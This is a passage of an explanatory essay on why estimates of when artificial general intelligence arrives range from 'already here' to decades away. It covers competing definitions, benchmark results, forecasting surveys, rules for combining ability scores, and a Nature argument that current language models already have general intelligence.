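# Why some say AGI has arrived and others say it is decades away

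## The two claims and the evidence they share

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with roughly the breadth and level of ability of a human being. Researchers, companies and forecasters have never agreed on how much breadth that takes, or on which human being to measure against. In 2026 their answers about when AGI arrives were more than 20 years apart. On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived, while congratulating OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra, a model launched three days earlier and trained on Nvidia chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). In April and May the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and practised forecasters, had considered much the same question. The Forecasting Research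 Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's answer as 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

The panel answered before Astra's launch, but that doesn't explain the gap. Mike Knoop is a co-founder of ARC Prize, the foundation that tested Astra on launch day. He had the new scores when he wrote that the evidence for AGI was not there yet.

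Astra, like Claude and Gemini, is fundamentally a large language model, a program trained to predict the next word in a passage of text. To predict well, the model has to learn grammar and also a good deal about the world the text describes. An AI agent is a language model that is connected to tools, such as a browser or a company's files, and works through a task of many steps on its own, deciding at each step what to do next. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models with one another and with humans.

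A median forecast is the middle of a panel's answers, so half the panel named an earlier year. Each forecaster's own year is the one by which they think the event is as likely as not to happen. With a median of 2050, the event could therefore happen before 2050. The LEAP experts' median figures also included a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065, on the same condition.

### Where the term came from

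Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security. He meant machines that match or beat the brain in complexity and speed, and that could replace people almost anywhere industry or the military needs intelligence. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who later popularized the term, had not heard of Gubrud's use of it when he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 and wanted a less provocative title than "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the phrase. Goertzel liked the echo of the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. He also acknowledged that no real system will ever be totally general, and that nobody has a clear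 idea what "intelligence" means outside abstract mathematics.

A vague definition of AGI does no harm when the term is a book title or a small research community's name for its work, but it matters once people use the term for a goal to be reached. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes how the meaning changed. The early community expected machines to pass the human level and keep improving, and Goertzel still calls that level "an arbitrary point". Many people now use AGI to mean something superhuman. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, objects that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. By his definition, AGI arrived with those models, as he and Peter Norvig wrote in 2023. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the early community,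 would expect a truly intelligent system to read far less than a person and learn better from it, and by that standard AGI has not arrived. The two could hold these opposite views while agreeing about everything models have done.

OpenAI changed the meaning of AGI again, from broad cognitive ability to performance at paid work. It defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*).

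### What both sides cite

Nearly every version of the argument starts with benchmark scores. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar interactive environments without written instructions, so the system has to work out the goal. Astra scored 99.9% with one harness (the software around a model during a test) and 62.7% with another. People who think AGI is here quote the higher score. ARC Prize itself published both and said it was not claiming AGI.

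Another piece of shared evidence is the length of task a model can finish alone, which METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, measures by the time a skilled person would need. In May it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos could complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that would take such a person 3 hours and 6 minutes. One reader sees most of a working morning handed to a machine, while another notices that the tasks all involve software.

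New mathematics is the most startling evidence and the least settled. Inc. Russia reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude, on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The original proof ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. A week later, Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished a series of independent technical checks, and the main ones succeeded. The Clay Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not recognised the problem as solved. Even if it does, a sceptic can accept the proof and still point out that machine-checked mathematics is about the most favourable field for these systems, because right and wrong answers are so easy to tell apart.

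Agents now also act outside the laboratory. Huang's September post was his second such declaration of the year. In the first, he pointed to the popularity of agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived* (2026). Both sides can use the agents' behavior as evidence, because a system that acts on its own shows both its ability and how far its makers can vouch for it. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

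The measured effects on what firms produce, however, are modest. Sceptics take this as a sign that the scores overstate what the systems can do. The usual reply is that diffusion, the spread of a capability into actual use, always lags behind the capability. Goertzel's experience is consistent with both views. He told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that he gets more done with it.

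### From evidence to a date

Getting from any of this to a year takes four steps, though people usually take them in one breath.

1. There is the evidence: the scores, incidents and economic figures that a person has seen and trusts.
2. From it comes a judgement of what the system can do. A score is a fact about one test under one set of conditions. "It could do a junior analyst's job" is a conclusion that somebody draws from such facts.
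3. The judgement meets a threshold, the condition that a system must satisfy to count as AGI.
4. If the system falls short, somebody has to estimate how fast the remaining gap will close, and that gives the date.

Two people can share any three of these and still give opposite answers. For example, two people who differ only in the evidence they have seen might both accept 90% on ARC-AGI-3 as AGI, though few people actually would. If one has read only about the 99.9% score and the other only about the 62.7% score, the same reasoning would lead the first to say AGI has arrived and the second to say it has not.

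Two people can accept the same evidence, METR's measurements, and the same threshold, most office work, and still disagree. One takes a three-hour software task as a fair sample of office work. The other argues, like the sceptics in Hastings-Woodhouse's survey of the debate, that software is where these systems should be expected to do best, because success is easy to verify, while ordinary jobs involve conflicting feedback and context that is hard to give a machine. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic, are close to a real example of this disagreement. In a comparison of their views that R&D World published in the spring of 2026, both describe current models as jagged, meaning superb at some tasks and poor at others that any person can do. Brockman expects the models to get better within a couple of years at the basic tasks they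 still struggle with, while Marcus attributes the unevenness to a structural fault that he first wrote about in 1998.

That same spring, Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved, by which he meant an agent that builds a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Someone whose threshold for AGI is the ability to build Nvidia can accept his assessment of what these agents can do and still conclude that AGI is not here.

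The remaining disagreement is about how to extend the trend. In October 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse used one METR series to estimate when models will be able to complete projects that take a person a month. If the length of task they can complete doubles every seven months, as it had over the whole series, they will reach that point by the end of the decade. If it doubles every four months, as it did in 2024–25, they will reach it in 2027. Someone who expects the money for ever larger computing clusters to run out around 2030 can use the same chart to predict a far later date.

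The last step, projecting trends across the remaining gap, applies only to people who think AGI has not arrived. Differences over trends can put their forecasts decades apart. The claim that AGI has arrived rests entirely on evidence, judgement and threshold, so Huang and a LEAP panellist who expects AGI in 2050 cannot be disagreeing only about trends.

In practice, the steps also affect one another. Musser notes that with each advance, from chess to Go to chatbots, the field changed its standard so that machines still fell short. Believers call this moving the goalposts, and sometimes it is. But someone who sees a machine pass the old test while little else changes can honestly conclude either that AGI came and mattered less than expected, or that the test was a poor stand-in for what everybody had in mind.

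### A spread of positions

People give dates for the arrival of AGI that cover nearly every year from now to decades away, and they keep changing their estimates.

Huang, Brockman and Agüera y Arcas give the earliest dates. Brockman said at Astra's launch that for him personally, "I do think we're there", and Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived several years ago. Others expect it within about three years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 by the following May, and 2028 or 2029 in the autumn, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and economists pay attention, which is a reason to read the exact years loosely. Legg, who suggested the term AGI, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50%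 to 65% in November, Inc. Russia reported.

Such views can change quickly, as they have at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) shows that two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. A METR report then estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher, a narrower milestone than AGI, moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The group's forecasters put the probability of a system that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

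Several well-known sceptics have said that AGI is about ten years away, which was a bold forecast not long ago. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, put it at roughly a decade on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting firm, contrasted his reasons with *AI 2027*, presenting them as the case for slower progress. Helen Toner, formerly on OpenAI's board, has collected examples of once-sceptical people who now think that AGI could come within ten years, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites her list. Marcus is harder to place by date because he doubts that AGI is the right goal at present.

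The dates in the 2040s and beyond come mostly from surveys. Machine-learning researchers polled by the group AI Impacts in 2023 gave 2047, compared with 2060 in its survey the year before. Superforecasters on the LEAP panel, who have unusually good records at prediction, also gave 2047. A panel's median can hide a lot of disagreement, though. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts across all their questions came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even so, the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of the AI companies were saying.

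There is only a short record for judging which of these groups deserves more trust. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* cautions that publishing AI papers takes a different skill from forecasting the field. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated it, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd is not a neutral judge, since he argued in 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but LEAP's own results also suggest that experts underestimated progress. Its median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure for Mythos that was only slightly lower. Underestimating the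 next eight months does not make a forecaster wrong about 2050, but it does make the later AGI dates look more likely to be revised earlier than pushed back.

Some forecasts will be hard to score. The *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October, ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions every year, and of the previous ten he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that this prediction does not define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone would grade it.

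## How the definition of AGI sets the date

The definition of AGI could decide whether Benaich's "AGI 2027" prediction counts as right. A definition specifies which abilities count, how good a system has to be at each one, and how many it needs at the same time. Someone can therefore hold the same beliefs about the technology and get "almost now" from one definition and "two decades" from another.

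### What each definition requires

OpenAI's standard of "most economically valuable work" comes from its 2018 charter, which also requires the systems to be "highly autonomous". A system would fail this standard if it beat people only when someone directed every step, or only at a single profession. It's unclear whether "most" refers to hours worked, wages paid or occupations, whether the system must beat average workers or the best ones, and whether physical labour counts. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), who introduced Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" in *Position*, infer from OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 that it had non-physical work in mind.

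Their own scheme replaces the single line with a grid. One side of the grid is breadth. A system is narrow if it handles a clearly defined set of tasks, and general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The other side is performance, which has five levels:

- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
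- Expert: at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Exceptional: at or above the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than every human.

"Skilled" people are those who have the skill being tested, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate English speakers. A general system is rated at a level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, and it may be far better at some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI, although it was already Competent at short essays and simple code.

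Some apparent contradictions about AGI are claims about different levels of the grid. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote in 2023 that AGI was already here, they were describing the grid's Emerging AGI level. Legg's older definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, fits Competent AGI. Morris and colleagues match the definition in OpenAI's charter with Exceptional AGI, two levels higher.

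Morris and colleagues decline to say what percentage of tasks counts as "most" in the grid. They expect the right figure to be very high but below 100%, since individual people are generally intelligent without being able to do everything. The grid also has only two values for breadth, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, think that is too coarse and propose five degrees instead. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such measures, these degrees depend on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

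Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to remove the vagueness by borrowing a list of abilities from psychology. By their definition, an AI counts as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. For the list they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew from more than a century of test results and that most clinical intelligence tests now follow. The human map is longer than theirs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts sixteen broad abilities in one version of it, six of which, such as touch and smell, are physical or sensory and have no place in the machine version. Each of the ten machine abilities is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. These are the scores from October 2025:

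| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

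GPT-5 had a jagged ability profile, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. The test measures memory storage with requests such as recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. GPT-5's total score was more than double GPT-4's, but it gained no points in memory storage.

How serious that zero is depends on how one treats workarounds. A model with no lasting memory can still reread an entire project at the start of each session, and a model that misremembers facts can search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions". They argue that the workarounds are inefficient, break down on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context, and give a false impression of generality. Google DeepMind's more recent framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), instead recommends testing the whole system,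 including built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest and nobody uses the model alone. The paper admits that, awkwardly, a model then becomes more intelligent when somebody improves its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. People can therefore disagree about whether an agent that consults its own notes has a memory, even when they agree on what it did.

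Burnell and colleagues also list ten items, but they drop mathematics and speed as separate entries and add attention, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and social cognition, among others. They compare AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. These adults are easier to outperform than the skilled adults in the 2023 definition, but one of the profiles Burnell and colleagues describe requires beating the median on all ten faculties, while a Competent AGI has to do so only on most tasks.

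François Chollet, who created the first ARC puzzles, doesn't think a list of skills measures intelligence, however long it is. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The definition takes account of priors (what the system has built in from the start), experience (what it has practised or read since) and generalization difficulty (roughly how far the new tasks are from anything it has met). If two systems play a game equally well but one needed a thousand times more practice, the other is more intelligent. With enough training data, a system with very little intelligence in this sense can become highly skilled.

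Chollet's definition sets no threshold for AGI, so it gives no date until somebody adds one, such as learning as efficiently as a person across everything people can learn. Bach's complaint that models read far more than any human is also about learning efficiency. Chollet does not present his definition as the only correct one.

### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

The verdicts below are based on results released around Astra's launch in September 2026. "Untested" means those results don't include the comparison the definition requires. The last four rows are the definitions used in the best-known surveys and forecasts.

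| Definition | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter | Highly autonomous; outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Untested against workers across the economy |
| Levels of AGI: Emerging | Unskilled human level or somewhat better on most cognitive tasks | Met; ChatGPT already had this rating in 2023 |
| Levels of AGI: Competent | Median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Untested; the framework has no agreed set of tasks |
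| Levels of AGI: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Untested, for the same reason |
| Ten-ability score | 100 out of 100 | Untested; the original scores stop at GPT-5 |
| DeepMind's ten faculties | Above the human median on all ten (one possible line) | Untested; several faculties lack good tests |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | No fixed line; human efficiency is the natural one | Untested beyond game-like environments |
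| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | Not met; Astra cannot do physical work unaided |
| Full automation of labor (AI Impacts) | All occupations fully automatable | Not met, for the same reason |
| LEAP | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Untested |
| Metaculus | Four conditions, one of them robotic | Untested on the robotic condition |

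The claim that AGI has arrived has held since 2023 under the lowest level of AGI in the DeepMind grid. It fails under the two AI Impacts definitions, which also cover physical work. Under the definitions in between, people mostly argue about tests that nobody had run when Astra came out.

The charter is the most interesting of the untested rows because OpenAI wrote it and also built Astra. Greg Brockman closed the launch briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", and Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, presented the remark alongside the charter. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits the charter's definition into breadth and autonomy, and finds that Astra has moved further towards autonomy than any earlier OpenAI model. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer,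 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate multi-step workflows.

A score of 41.4% looks low, but it can't settle whether a system outperforms humans at most work unless we know how office workers would score on the same workflows. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review of the evidence for Astra, notes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test when they said AGI was here.

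New tests will fill some of these gaps, though not all of them soon. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good existing tests are public, so a model's training data may include the answers.

### Any, average or every

Even if everybody agreed on ten abilities and on what human level means for each, they could still disagree about the date of AGI because they could use different rules for combining the ten. Under an "any" rule, AGI arrives when the first ability reaches human level. Few people would defend that as a definition, but anyone who takes one spectacular result for the arrival of AGI is using it. Under an "every" rule, AGI arrives when the last ability reaches human level. Under an "average" rule, strengths can make up for weaknesses, and the date depends on what average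 score counts as AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues add up scores for ten equally weighted parts and set AGI at 100, which requires full marks in every part. Below 100, the total works like an average and only measures progress towards AGI. They warn against relying on it because a system with 90 points and no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) shows how much an AGI score depends on the rule for combining ability scores. Fourati applies a family of averages with one adjustable number, p, to the same ability scores. At p = 1 the result is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores lower the result more, until in the limit it equals the lowest score. GPT-5 gets 58% at p = 1 (a point above the published figure), 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0 and roughly zero at p = −1. Fourati's preferred measure averages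 the results over p from −1 to 1 and gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

The 16% is somewhat suspect. At p = 0 the formula multiplies the ten scores together, so a single zero should make the result zero. Fourati avoids that by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, and a different tiny number would have produced a different percentage. Still, GPT-5 was past halfway to AGI or had barely started, depending on how far strength in mathematics can make up for weakness in memory, and no new fact about GPT-5 would settle that. A system that scored 100 in every area would get 100 from all these averages, because it would have no weaknesses to weigh.

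*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) contains an even stricter version of the "every" rule. Each family of abilities, such as reasoning or memory, gets the score of its worst test, and every family has to clear its own threshold. A single badly chosen test could indefinitely prevent any system from counting as AGI.

A simple calculation shows how these rules affect dates. Suppose each of ten abilities has a 50% chance of reaching human level within five years. Suppose also that the abilities progress independently, and that any ability still below human level has the same chance of reaching it each year, about 13%.

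The chance that a given ability is still short of human level after t years is 2^(−t/5). It is one half at five years, a quarter at ten, and so on. From there:

- **Any.** All ten are still short with probability 2^(−10t/5), which falls to one half after half a year. That is the median date for the first ability to arrive.
- **One given ability.** The median is 5 years, by assumption.
- **Every.** All ten have arrived with probability (1 − 2^(−t/5))^10, which reaches one half after about 19.5 years.

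On average, AI still lacks five of the abilities after five years, two and a half after ten, and a bit more than one after fifteen, and it probably doesn't gain the last one until nearly the twentieth year. Someone with these beliefs could therefore say, without contradiction, both that AGI is almost here and that it is two decades away.

Using the average across abilities gives a date in between, which depends on the pass mark. If each ability counts as either present or absent, the expected average is 50% after five years and 75% after ten. Requiring nine abilities out of ten instead of all ten cuts the median from 19.5 years to about 13, and requiring eight cuts it to just under 10. (Eight out of ten is the standard in a test that Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed, although their ten items are tasks.) Lengthening the list has less effect. Requiring all sixteen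 of the human abilities instead of ten moves the "every" date from 19.5 years to about 23.

If all ten abilities reach human level at the same moment, rather than independently, the median wait is five years whether AGI is defined by the first ability to arrive, the last or any in between. The chance that all ten arrive within five years rises from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 2, even though the forecast for each ability is unchanged.

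A good part of the dispute about dates depends on the empirical question of whether machine abilities move as one general factor or separately. In people, mental abilities are strongly linked. Those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory puts a single general factor at the top of its hierarchy. Machines show some sign of the same pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues cite 2024 work by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and others, who found that many different AI capabilities correlate highly with the amount of computation used in training.

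The GPT scores fit that picture only partly. Seven abilities improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while speed and both kinds of long-term memory stayed the same. Two models from one company are weak evidence, but even a strong common factor wouldn't by itself make the abilities arrive at the same time. Ten children who grow at the same rate still reach a given height in different years if they start at different heights. Someone who expects the first and last abilities to arrive close together has to believe both that the abilities share a cause of growth and that none starts far behind, but GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage.

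DeepMind's standard of scoring above the median on all ten faculties is demanding. Only one person in 1,024 would meet it if the ten faculties were independent in people, and half would if they were perfectly correlated. The actual share is somewhere in between, so a system that met the standard would be better rounded than most of the adults in the comparison group.

### Three events with three dates

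Even a complete definition of ability leaves open which event the date refers to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, separates technical capability from operational deployment and from the transformation of society. A capability date is when a system can do the work, a deployment date is when firms and governments have it doing the work, and a transformation date is when the economy and daily life have changed as a result. Someone who put these at 2028, 2040 and 2055 could honestly give any of the three as the date AGI arrives.

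Morris and colleagues define AGI by capability. They argue that a system that has shown it can do the required tasks is an AGI even if nobody deploys it, because law, ethics and public opinion can all keep a capable system out of use. OpenAI's charter is less clear about whether AGI must be deployed. Its phrase "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" could refer to performance on tests or to work done in the labour market. Morris and colleagues note that a definition based on economic value seems to imply deployment, since an unused system produces no value.

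Even when a system is allowed to be deployed, how well it works can depend on its users' skill. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2, an early image generator, Expert because it drew better than most people could. But they thought it might be only Competent in practice, since most users couldn't write the instructions that got the best out of it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that a technology in use changes society only if it keeps improving, spreads through the whole economy and leads to complementary inventions, and generality alone doesn't guarantee any of these.

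Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that a narrow product can also be very profitable, as the iPhone was. Under a profit-based definition, AGI could arrive before AI has general ability, or never arrive if competition drove prices down.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116 for full automation of labor, a gap of 69 years. Sarma and colleagues, whose report was drafted by language models under human direction and checking, say the later date is later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. Deployment can't fully explain the gap, because the survey defines full automation of labor as the point at which all occupations could be automated, whether or not anyone has automated them.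 80,000 Hours finds the gap hard to explain, given that occupations are just bundles of tasks. Perhaps respondents imagined that people would keep a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or perhaps they didn't think the two questions through. The gap is better evidence that wording affects forecasts than that deployment takes seven decades.

Sarma and colleagues don't think definitions account for the whole disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines, even when they use the same definition.

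### Do sceptics move the goalposts?

Definitions can also change after the evidence comes in, which leads to accusations of moving the goalposts. Hendrycks and colleagues, several of whom take AI seriously, describe AGI as "a constantly moving goalpost". If the standard rises whenever machines get close to meeting it, we can't learn anything about machines from the claim that AGI is decades away.

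Sceptics reply that the old test was only a proxy for intelligence. Playing chess well seemed to require general intelligence because every good chess player had been a person. Once a machine could play chess well and do nothing else, playing chess well was no longer evidence of general intelligence, and it would have been silly to keep using it as the test.

This reply is sometimes clearly right. In Turing's imitation game, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text, and modern language models pass some versions of it. Morris and colleagues, who work at a company trying to build AGI, conclude that the game can't serve as the criterion because in practice it shows how easy people are to fool. They cite Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 description of a very simple chat program. The test's weakness was therefore public half a century before language models passed it, so it isn't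 an excuse invented afterwards for dropping the test.

Chollet's standard also predates the current models. He wrote in 2019 that skill is merely the output of intelligence, and in a later remark quoted in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), he calls intelligence a process and skill "the output of that process". A sceptic who says in 2026 that Astra's high scores show skill but leave its efficiency at learning in doubt is using a standard that is seven years old and has not changed since. One can still reject that standard, and the same 2024 dialogue includes a doubt that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency.

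In 2022 Marcus described AGI as flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to human intelligence or beyond it, so his complaints about unreliable models are consistent with his earlier definition. He also named five tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. Machines have since made progress on these tasks. OpenAI says it used Astra to formalize and check a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, though the proof still awaits independent scrutiny. Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen needs a robot, which most definitions of AGI don't require. Keeping that task would delay AGI until robots can do it, while dropping it would lower the standard Marcus set in 2022.

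People who announce that AGI has arrived also shift their standards. Huang announced its arrival in September, which is odd if he was right when he announced it in March (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*). OpenAI put AGI at the centre of its 2018 charter but gave it less weight in new principles in April 2026 (heise online, *OpenAI redefines its mission*, 2026). Days before Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

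Anyone who replies that an old test was only a proxy should be able to name what it failed to predict. "It passed the exam but can't do the job" is a good reply because others can check whether the system does the job. Saying "It passed the exam but isn't really intelligent" is only enough if something observable would count as real intelligence. Otherwise, the speaker could give the same reply whatever test the system passed.

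A standard is also harder to change when the people applying it didn't write it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of the main families of definitions, gives the ten-ability approach partial credit on this point. The approach uses a structure of human abilities that psychologists settled on long before anyone needed to judge a chatbot, and the people scoring the chatbot can't revise that structure. They can still choose how to adapt human tests for machines and how to weight and combine the abilities. The audit also finds it unclear whether a system that waits for a person's prompt at each step can qualify as AGI under this approach. OpenAI's definition seems to rule that out by requiring "highly autonomous" systems.

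The ten-ability definition offers a future test of the charge, because Marcus co-wrote it with Yoshua Bengio and others who worry that AI is advancing very fast. In October 2025 they wrote that a score of 100 was unlikely within the next year. If a later model scores 100 and Marcus still says it isn't AGI, he will need to explain what the ten abilities left out.

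## The argument that AGI has already arrived

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case that AGI is already here. Its four authors are academics at the University of California San Diego. Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks are philosophers, Mikhail Belkin works on machine learning, and Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist. *Nature* invited the piece and published it as a comment in February 2026, seven months before GPT-6 Astra, so its argument was about weaker models than the ones people debate now.

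### The argument in *Nature*

They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence: "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". From there the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Human beings have general intelligence.
2. Having it means having enough breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and enough depth (doing well in them). Clear cases, like people, show how much is enough.
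3. We credit other people with general intelligence because of how they behave, talk and solve problems. Nobody looks inside their heads first.
4. It would be unfair to ask more of a machine than of a person, so the same kind of evidence should count for both.
5. Current language models supply that evidence, and more of it than we usually ask of a person.
6. So current language models have general intelligence.

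Chen and colleagues take care to explain what general intelligence does not require. Johnson, who wrote the university's account of the comment, lists the exclusions. A generally intelligent being can make mistakes, since even experts make them in their own fields. It can be very bad at whole subjects, since nobody masters everything. Its mind can work quite differently from a human one, and it doesn't have to outdo humans, because that would be superintelligence. Requiring a machine to match number theorists at number theory and physicists at physics would set a test that no person has ever passed.

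Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels of difficulty. The lowest is the Turing-test level, which requires basic literacy and the ability to hold a conversation. Another group at San Diego found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, well above the rate for the actual humans. The second is expert level, such as gold-medal performance at mathematical olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues say that current models have reached the first two levels and that the third can't be a requirement, since hardly any humans reach it.

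Philosophers call this reasoning an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for what you have seen. If your neighbour does the crossword, mends a bicycle and explains a joke, the best explanation is that your neighbour is intelligent. You can conclude this without a brain scan, though no single feat would be enough to establish it.

Johnson quotes Chen as saying, "Insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too." This conditional claim is more careful than "AGI has arrived", and much weaker than what most people take that phrase to mean. It doesn't imply that the models can do most jobs or that they will soon transform the economy. Chen and colleagues treat speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of general intelligence, but don't include them in its definition.

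The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Some critics think the argument sets the wrong requirements for general intelligence. Others mostly accept the requirements but deny that behaviour is as good a guide to a machine's mind as it is to a person's.

### Objections to the definition

Chen and colleagues answer a long list of objections, and several of their replies amount to saying that intelligence doesn't need what the critic asks for. For example, critics say a mind needs a body. Chen and colleagues reply that we would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking lost none of his intelligence when he could interact with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. They call insisting on a body an anthropocentric bias.

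In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Daniel Story found it odd that this argument involves defining general intelligence by the tasks humans can do and then calling it biased to count one of those tasks. A radio alien may well be intelligent, but if it lacks some core human abilities, it doesn't obviously fit the definition.

This seems right to me as a criticism of the text, so to speak, but it does limited damage on the subject of bodies.

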